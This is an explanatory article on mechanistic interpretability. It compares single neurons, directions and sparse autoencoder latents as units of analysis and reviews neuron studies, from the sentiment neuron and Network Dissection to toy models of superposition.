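# Sparse autoencoder features and single neurons as units for analysing neural networks

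## Neurons, directions and features

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic on the numbers they receive. Training sets the parameters of that arithmetic, sometimes billions of them. Developers design the training procedure, but they don't specify what the network learns from it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find this out after training by studying the network's internal computation as well as its outputs.

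*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining a neural network into three steps: break the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypothesis. A poor choice of components undermines the later steps. Early researchers used single neurons, but many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Most of the field then moved to directions, which combine many neurons, and to the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns many directions from a layer's activity. Neurons became a contender again in 2026, when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that they can match sparse autoencoders for tracing how a language model arrives at an output.

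### Activations as lists of numbers

A layer's response to an input is a list of numbers, called its activations. One can picture a list of 512 activations as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. A neuron is one entry in the list. Researchers study neuron 37, for example, by looking for inputs that make the 37th number large.

A direction is a weighted combination of the entries. The activation along a direction is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its weight. Neurons are the directions in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, and they make up a tiny fraction of all possible directions.

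Suppose a layer of an image model has only two neurons, P and Q. A cat in the picture adds 1 to P and 1 to Q, while a car adds 1 to P and 2 to Q.

| Picture contains | P | Q | 2P − Q | Q − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a car | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

P has the same value for a cat as for a car. Q is higher for a car than for a cat, so no cut-off on Q picks out the pictures with cats. But 2P − Q equals 1 when there is a cat and 0 otherwise, whatever else is in the picture, and Q − P does the same for cars. A researcher who inspected the neurons one at a time would find that both respond to cats and cars, and would miss that the layer distinguishes them perfectly.

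Each property in this example has two directions. The presence of a cat adds (1, 1) to the activations, which is the direction along which the network writes the property. The weights (2, −1) give the direction that reads it back without interference from the car. Writing and reading directions line up only when the properties' writing directions are at right angles to one another, and here they are not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if it is the sum of each property's strength multiplied by that property's own direction. The step from properties to activations has to be linear, but the properties themselves can be very complicated, nonlinear functions of the input.

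A basis is a set of directions that can be combined in exactly one way to produce any possible list of activations. It has as many members as the list has entries. The two neurons are one basis for the toy layer, and the writing directions for cat and car are another. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, stresses that neurons can be polysemantic simply because the layer represents properties along a basis other than the neurons. Superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has entries, is another possible cause and is harder to undo.

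### Where neurons sit in a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. These numbers start as a learned code for the token, and each layer adds to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers can exchange information only through it.

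Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. If *r* is the stream before the layer, *a* the attention output and *m* the MLP output, the stream after the layer is *r* + *a* + *m*.

Neurons are in the MLP. The MLP's input, *x*, is the current residual stream after a normalisation step has rescaled it. A matrix *W* converts *x* into a longer list, typically four times as long as the stream. A simple nonlinear function φ then acts on each entry separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The result, *h* = φ(*Wx*), is the list of MLP activations, and its entries are the neurons. A second matrix *V* converts *h* back to the stream's length, and the layer adds this MLP output, *m* = *Vh*, to the stream. A neuron therefore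 has one set of weights in *W*, which determines what activates it, and another in *V*, which determines what it adds to the stream when active.

Many recent models, including Meta's Llama 3, use a gated MLP. Two input matrices each produce a long vector, and the MLP applies the nonlinearity to only one of them before multiplying the two entry by entry. Each product is a neuron's activation and, unlike the activation of a ReLU neuron, can be strongly negative as well as positive.

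The MLP activations are easy to confuse with the MLP output. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of neurons with learned units used the MLP output to represent neurons. Each entry of that output is a mixture of thousands of neurons, combined by *V*.

### Why some coordinates are special

Everything that takes information from the residual stream or adds information to it does so through a matrix. If the whole stream were rotated, so that each coordinate became a mixture of the old ones, and the matrices were adjusted to compensate, the model would compute the same function. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect coordinate 37 of the stream to be more meaningful than any other direction. The same is true of the MLP output, which goes straight into the stream.

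Rotating the MLP activations before the nonlinearity and rotating them back afterwards can change what the network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. Suppose two hidden units have the values (1, −1) before ReLU. ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

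Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "privileged basis" in their 2021 paper for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way, which encourages properties to line up with them. Properties are encouraged to do so because ReLU can cleanly cut off weak or spurious evidence for a property that has its own neuron, and therefore its own threshold. When a property is spread over many neurons, each threshold applies to a mixture of properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates of a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues argue there that it makes sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable only if it belongs to such a basis. They also warn that a privileged basis does not guarantee that properties will line up with neurons, since other pressures can push them away.

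The residual stream does not quite fit this reasoning. In large transformers, a few of its coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any others, which should not happen if all directions are equivalent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. The outliers remained when they removed the coordinate-dependent part of the normalisation step. Models with random rotations built in between the stream and the layers trained just as well as ordinary ones, and their streams showed no special coordinates. This counts against rounding errors as the cause and suggests that the model does not need the outliers. The remaining candidate was Adam, a widely used training algorithm, which rescales the update to each parameter separately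 and so makes training depend on the choice of coordinates. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on LessWrong, supports this explanation. It found that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam did not develop a privileged basis in its stream. The follow-up tested only one small model this way, but the outliers look like a side effect of training and give little reason to analyse the stream coordinate by coordinate.

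### Three meanings of "feature"

Debates about whether to analyse networks by neurons or by other units often use the word "feature", which researchers define in different ways. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define features as interpretable properties of the input that the model computes, such as the presence of a cat. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead defines them as directions in the model's activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit in the wide layer of a sparse autoencoder, and how such units relate to human concepts is still to be determined. The paper's title makes sense only under this third definition, because a learned unit labelled "coffee" can be active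 on a text about coffins even though the text is not about coffee.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion over the word "feature" to a distinction that philosophers of mind draw between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is whatever carries the information in the system, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what the information is about. Which contents a model represents is a separate research question from whether it carries them on single neurons or on other directions. Better vocabulary would not remove all of the confusion, though. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also lists neurons and circuit nodes among the things called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

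The terms are least confusing when "feature" means the property of the input that the model is supposed to represent, "direction" means the weighted combination of activations, and "latent" means one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" for the same reason. With these definitions, the claim that a given latent corresponds to a feature of the model needs evidence.

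Even with this usage, it is hard to say which properties count as features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature just as it counts "cat". "Any property that a human can understand" is too narrow, because a model that predicts the shapes of proteins may rely on chemical structures that no chemist has yet described. They tentatively chose the third definition, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They concede that this is slightly circular. The definition also treats a neuron dedicated to one property as the ideal case, although the same paper did much to explain why real neurons fall short of that ideal.

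### What would make a unit natural

Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as carving a network "at its joints". The phrase suggests that networks have natural divisions and that a good method would find them. People who call a unit natural, real or fundamental mean one or more of the following, and each needs its own test.

1. A person can understand it. There is a description of when the unit is active that holds up on varied inputs, and it fits what the unit does further on in the network.
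2. Few units are active at once. The usual measure is L0, the average number of units active at one token. A separate demand, which also goes by the name of sparsity, is that a small number of units should account for a given behaviour.
3. Changing it changes behaviour predictably. Researchers set the unit to zero or to its average (ablation), or turn it up, and check whether the output shifts as the description implies.
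4. The set is complete. One can rebuild the layer's activations from the units, run the model on the rebuilt version, and measure how much worse it performs.
5. Its members do not break down further. A unit for "red car" fails if it is only a combination of units for "red" and "car".
6. Independent runs find the same set. For a learned dictionary, this means training it again on the same model from a different random starting point.
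7. The network's own computation uses it. It is not enough that a researcher can push the activations along a direction and alter the output, since the network might never make use of that direction unprompted.

Several of these criteria come from explicit proposals. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is a unique and complete list of atomic, or indivisible, features. Their definition does not mention sparsity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) instead asked that people be able to interpret when a unit is active and what its downstream effects are, and that the units together explain a significant portion of what the layer does.

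A set of units can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. The neurons of an MLP are complete, because together they are the activations. Anyone who examines the same model finds the same neurons, and the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. But Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and it is hard to see how a person could use such a neuron. A random rotation of the neurons is just as complete but does badly on almost all the other tests.

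Sparsity doesn't guarantee that units are intelligible either. A dictionary with a separate latent for every example in the data would have one latent active at a time and no reconstruction error on those examples, but it would explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Because training favours the lower loss, it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no two units are ever active together.

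Sharkey and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder decomposes a layer's activations, which are the inputs and outputs of the network's mechanisms. The mechanisms themselves are in the weights and nonlinearities. A latent can therefore be easy to describe, and even useful for steering the model, even if we don't know how the network computes the corresponding quantity or whether it uses that quantity as a unit.

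Researchers disagree about whether any one set of units could pass all seven tests. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in different models favoured the first view. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be a single true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without holding that only one of these levels is real, and on this view the right units for controlling a model's output may differ from the right units for detecting deception. Leask and colleagues think sparse autoencoders may be useful even if their latents are not canonical, with the size of the autoencoder chosen to suit the task.

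## How single neurons became the unit of analysis and why researchers gave them up

### One cell or a pattern of cells

The idea that a single neuron might stand for a single thing comes from neuroscience. By the early 1970s, physiologists had found cells in animals' visual systems that respond to particular patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle. In *Single units and sensation* (1972), Horace Barlow drew on these findings to propose a "neuron doctrine" for perception. He argued that what we perceive at any moment corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level cells, each of which signals something about as complex as the meaning of a word. He expected a scene to activate many cells in combination. A more extreme version of the idea is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that is active only when a person sees or thinks of her grandmother.

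In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and other builders of artificial neural networks argued for distributed representations, in which each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. This increases the number of items a network can represent. Ten units that are each on or off can represent ten items if each item has its own unit, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. Similar items can also have overlapping patterns, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others. However, when several items are present at once, their combined pattern may fit other combinations equally well, making it unclear which items are present.

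In a 1986 chapter, Paul Smolensky treated units and patterns as two coordinate systems for the same activity. In a linear network, both systems give a complete description with laws of the same form, so there is no reason to prefer units. Once each unit applies a nonlinearity, the two are no longer equivalent, for the same reason that rotating activations before a ReLU changes the result.

Evidence from brains did not settle whether single neurons are the right unit of analysis. Some human neurons respond to pictures of one particular person, most famously the actress Jennifer Aniston, but some theories hold that the activity of a whole brain region carries the information. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that different brain regions use different codes, and they see a parallel in the layers of language models.

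### Neurons that people could read

Artificial networks are easier to inspect than brains because every activation is available. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei studied networks that process text one character at a time and carry a list of numbers, called memory cells, from each character to the next. The networks were trained only to predict the next character, yet some individual cells tracked the length of the current line, or whether the text was inside quotation marks or brackets. In a blog post that year, Karpathy estimated that only about 5% of the cells were interpretable.

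The best-known example came two years later, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier to the units to separate positive from negative film reviews, and found that it relied heavily on one unit. This "sentiment neuron" alone classified about 92.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed its value high or low as the network generated text, the network produced positive or negative reviews respectively.

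The neuron carried information about sentiment and could influence the output, but the network also represented sentiment in other units. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the neuron and found that a classifier trained on the remaining units did almost as well. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units could even beat the sentiment neuron.

Image models supplied the most carefully tested cases. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Cammarata and colleagues studied a handful of neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) counts seven lines of evidence in their two papers on these neurons, including tests on synthetic curves, tracing the weights that produce the response, and building their own curve detectors by setting weights by hand. Goh and colleagues (2021) found much more abstract neurons in CLIP, a model that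 OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, images of the word "spider" and pictures of the comic-book hero Spider-Man. These could count as one meaning or three, depending on how broadly the concept is defined.

These studies are strong evidence that some neurons have a meaning that holds up under testing. They are a poor guide to how common such neurons are, because the researchers picked the clearest cases they could find.

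### Neurons compared with random directions

A neuron with a clear meaning is weak evidence for using neurons as units of analysis if other directions in the layer look just as clear. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs. For single units, they collected the held-out images that activated each unit most. The images in each set had something in common, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom of the digit. They did the same for random directions, and those sets looked just as coherent. They concluded that the semantic information in the high layers is in the whole space of activations, not in the individual units.

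They judged the images by eye, without any quantitative measure, and looked only at the images furthest along each direction. Similar images tend to have similar activations, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to include a group of similar images, whether or not the network uses that direction.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual impression with a measurement. A unit in a convolutional network, the kind they studied, applies the same weights at every position of the image and so produces a map of activations. Their method compares such maps with images in which people have labelled the pixels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. They then scaled the map up to the size of the image and computed

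IoU = (area where the unit is above threshold and the concept is present) ÷ (area where at least one of these holds),

with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this "intersection over union" was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, the unit received the label with the highest score. The measure of a layer's interpretability was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

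Bau and colleagues used human raters to check the automatic labels. Raters had agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that Bau and colleagues had trained to recognise scenes. A second group, shown the top images for these 194 units, accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels.

The main experiment rotated this layer at random, so that each new coordinate mixed all 256 units. The number of detectors fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was partial. If meaning belonged to the space as a whole, as Szegedy and colleagues thought, the number should have stayed about the same. The rotation destroyed no information, because a network that undoes it before the next layer gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

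*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a clear drop in both. The researchers also retrained the upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations, and reached 51.7% and 51.9% accuracy. One of their examples helps explain the earlier result. The top images for a rotated direction seemed to show a consistent head detector, but over the whole dataset the direction overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did.

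This is good evidence that neurons are special compared with random directions, but much weaker evidence that they are the best available directions, because a random rotation is easy to beat and the researchers did not search for a better one. The scoring was also lenient, since an overlap of 4% leaves most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. A unit that detects both cats and cars would receive only one of the two labels and still count as a success. The method could also miss units whose concept was not among the 1,197.

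The alignment with neurons depended on details of training. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly lowered the number of detectors, while accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to networks that generate images and acknowledged that it relies on interpretable units emerging during training.

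### Removing selective neurons

Readable neurons might still contribute little to what the network does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They measured each unit's class selectivity as (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is its average activation on the class that activates it most and *b* is its average on the others. A unit equally active for all classes scores 0, and one active for only one class scores 1. They then silenced units and recorded how far overall accuracy fell.

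Selective units were no more important than the rest. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, selectivity and importance had a correlation of −0.43, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. According to the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), networks in the same experiments that generalised well withstood ablation much better than those that had memorised their training data. If the networks that generalise best depend least on any single unit, closely studying a few neurons that look easy to interpret could give a misleading account of how those networks work.

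Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A 50-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points, so it would barely have shown in the earlier measure. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. Picking the worst of 365 drops will make any unit look somewhat important, but the damaged classes also matched what was in the images that activated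 the units most. When Zhou and colleagues measured a unit's importance by the drop in the worst-hit class, selective units were more important.

They also removed units in groups, choosing those that mattered most for a given class. Removing five such units lowered the class's score by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups made almost no difference. Each class depended mostly on a modest number of units, rather than on a single "bedroom cell" or a pattern over the whole layer.

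Ablation has a weakness that affects both sides of this exchange. It removes a neuron from a network that was trained with that neuron in place, as the review *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out. A unit can also look unimportant when others carry the same information. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore tested whether networks need to learn class selectivity at all, by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises it. In one network they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, whereas increasing it made networks perform worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter for learning in the first epochs, or passes through the training data.

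Class selectivity is also a narrow measure of whether a neuron has a clear meaning. Curve detectors are among the best-understood neurons in any network, but they would score low on class selectivity because curves occur in images of almost every class. The ablation studies show that networks can do without neurons dedicated to a single output class, but they don't establish whether networks can do without neurons that have some other clear meaning.

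### The turn to directions

Meanwhile, researchers kept finding neurons that seemed to have several meanings. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) generated images that activated chosen neurons as strongly as possible. For one hidden unit of an image classifier, the result was a blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub, and the procedure often produced the same hybrid for a neuron wherever it started. *Softmax Linear Units* distinguishes such neurons from those with several related triggers, like one that responds to both the sign outside a grocery shop and the shelves inside. The latter have a single, more abstract meaning, so a researcher who misses the connection between two triggers may mistake an abstract neuron for a polysemantic one.

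"Zoom In" (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues that set the agenda for mechanistic interpretability, defined features as directions. It is still often associated with the study of neurons because its most prominent examples, including the curve detectors, were neurons. Olah and colleagues preferred to discuss individual neurons where they could, but acknowledged that combinations of neurons would sometimes be more useful, especially where neurons are polysemantic, like one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They presented the claim that features are the fundamental units of networks as speculative.

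*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) named polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons to prefer directions to single neurons, and added that methods for reducing many activations to a few combinations often find directions that encode single features. By then the central question was whether superposition explained why networks mix several features in one neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* made the detailed case for this explanation in September 2022, but a test in large language models had appeared a few months earlier.

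### An architecture built for readable neurons

Language models made the problem more pressing. Elhage and colleagues report in *Softmax Linear Units* that, despite considerable effort, they had made very little progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any ordinary transformer. They tried to change the architecture so that features would line up with neurons. Their new activation function, SoLU, multiplies each entry of a list by its softmax, a positive share that is much larger for the largest entries and that sums to 1 over the list:

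SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*).

Large entries suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore favours putting features on single neurons.

With this change alone, SoLU models performed only as well as ordinary models that were 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales the whole list of activations to a standard size, straight after SoLU. To compare the neurons, they drew 60 at random from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, from one layer to 64. The raters were some of the paper's own authors, and they did not know which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at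 text where it was most active, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. This allowed the researchers to describe types of neuron they couldn't find before. Early layers often join tokens into words, middle layers contain more abstract neurons, such as one for numbers that count people, and late layers turn words back into tokens. In the 64-layer model, however, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

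The researchers also suspected that SoLU was hiding some features. A feature spread over many neurons is very small after SoLU, but if no neuron-aligned feature is active at the same time, the LayerNorm scales it back up and later layers can use it. The raters saw the activations before the LayerNorm, where such a feature is almost invisible. In an informal, unblinded check of one neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", one researcher sorted about a thousand examples and found that many more of the neuron's weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it.

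Elhage and colleagues took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because the model did well again once it could spread features over neurons. But a LayerNorm may also help simply by keeping activations at a convenient scale, which was the original reason for adding it. They later became more pessimistic about their interpretability measure too. The top examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when strongly active, and further experiments made them doubt that this is a good guide to the rest of its range.

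### Searching for the neurons behind a feature

Gurnee and colleagues chose a feature and looked for the neurons that represent it, rather than choosing a neuron and asking what it means. They used *k*-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most *k* neurons in a layer to predict whether the feature is present. Setting *k* = 1 finds the best single neuron, and larger values show how much other neurons improve the prediction. They trained these probes for more than 100 features, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

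The answer varied with the kind of feature and the layer's depth. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to the context of a whole passage, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, fixing a French neuron at zero increased the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and left other languages almost unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the increase was only 0.2%.

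In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to 21 compound expressions, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. They found many that separated the cases almost perfectly in the probing data. On a much wider range of text, however, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons' activations still distinguished "social security" from nearly everything else, because each neuron had different unrelated triggers. This is what one would expect if the feature is a direction that combines a few neurons. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

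Single examples of this kind are easier to establish than the general pattern. A group of neurons can predict a feature better than any one of them because the feature is a combination: a probe for living female football players might use one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "football", each with a single meaning. A neuron can also score highly on a feature and still respond to other things. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of more than 0.95 out of 1. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings, which the probing data had hardly sampled. Because they could have missed a rare second trigger in the same way, the researchers did not claim to have proved that the French neuron has only one meaning.

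### Automated explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Sparse probing needs labelled data for each feature, and human inspection is too slow for a whole model. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which they used GPT-4 in a three-step procedure to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older 48-layer model.

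1. GPT-4 received passages on which a neuron was highly active, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. A language model that had only this explanation predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other passages.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations, so that 1 meant a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relationship.

Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had an explanation that scored above 0.7. The score is a correlation, so 0.7 means the explanation accounts for about half of the variance in the neuron's activity. The test passages were a mix of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron. On random passages alone, the number fell to 732, or 0.2%.

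Low scores can have causes other than the neurons themselves, although many researchers took the result as evidence against neurons as units of analysis. GPT-4 may have missed a real pattern, a short sentence may be too little to express it, or the simulating model may have failed to apply a correct explanation. Explanations by human contractors also scored poorly, so GPT-4's limitations don't fully account for the low scores. The study gives a lower limit on how many neurons a short description can capture, but it provides little evidence about neurons whose single meaning is subtle or takes longer to state.

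Bills and colleagues also ran a small experiment in one layer, where they took random directions and repeatedly adjusted them to make them easier to explain. The random directions scored lower on average than the neurons, in line with the rotation test in *Network Dissection*, but the adjusted directions scored far higher than either. The comparison favoured the adjusted directions, because the researchers had tuned them to raise the same score they used to compare them with neurons.

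## The superposition argument for directions instead of neurons

The studies of single neurons did not explain why a network would spread features over several neurons when the nonlinearity favours giving each feature its own. The most influential explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features cannot all have their own neuron.

### Squeezing features through a bottleneck

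In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can do this in a setting where they knew the features, because they had made them up. Each input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature's value is 0 with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to pass the list through a layer of only *m* numbers, fewer than *n*, and rebuild it on the other side:

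*h* = *Wx*, *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Column *i* of *W*, written *Wᵢ*, is the direction that represents feature *i*. The network also reads the feature along this direction. It takes the activation of *h* along *Wᵢ*, adds a bias *bᵢ*, and replaces a negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance *Iᵢ*:

*L* = Σ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)², summed over features and inputs.

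The weights reflect that some features, such as floppy ears for a dog breed classifier, matter more to a task than others.

Without the ReLU, the best network represents the *m* most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the two most important ones each got their own dimension. At 80% sparsity, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

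Two opposing pressures explain the change. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ *Iᵢ*(1 − |*Wᵢ*|²)² + Σ *Iⱼ*(*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows as their directions overlap. The ReLU makes some of the interference free: when a single feature is active, any negative reading it causes on another feature becomes zero, which is the correct value.

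*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0). A network that represents only one feature and always outputs 0 for the other has an expected squared error of *p*. A network that gives them the directions 1 and −1 is wrong only when both are on and cancel out, so its expected error is 2*p*². If each feature is on a tenth of the time, the errors are 0.1 and 0.02. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half. This advantage depends on the ReLU, though, because a purely linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

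### Five features in two dimensions

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. The table gives the reading along each direction, before the bias and the ReLU, when the active features have the value 1.

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
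|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, leaving a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative bias can remove these too, if the directions are slightly longer to compensate. With directions of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the output is almost exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). However, weaker values shrink, so a true value of 0.5 comes out as about 0.27.

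The readings are much worse when several features are active at once. When features 1 and 3 are active, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. When all five are equally active, *h* is zero, as it is for an empty input, so no readout of any kind could tell the two cases apart.

These failures do little harm if they are rare. Elhage and colleagues found the regular pentagon with five equally important features that were each active 5% of the time. At that rate, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and only about 2% have two or more. At a rate of 50%, 81% of inputs would have two or more. As features become rarer, the harm from sharing falls faster than the benefit. Going from 5% to 0.5% makes inputs with exactly one active feature about eight times rarer and inputs with two or more about ninety times rarer.

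The pentagon probably matters less than the fact that features share dimensions. Larger networks of the same kind also produced triangles and tetrahedra, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that such neat shapes were at least partly specific to their set-up. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) studies a similar model with a different loss, and in that model features tend to share one large block of dimensions instead.

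### Nearly perpendicular directions

Two dimensions are a hard case because any five directions in a plane must overlap heavily. A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at exact right angles, but the number that can be nearly at right angles, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with *m*. This is because the overlap between two random directions is a sum of *m* small products, about half of them negative, which mostly cancel. The overlap's typical size is 1/√*m*, or about 0.7 in two dimensions and 0.01 in ten thousand.

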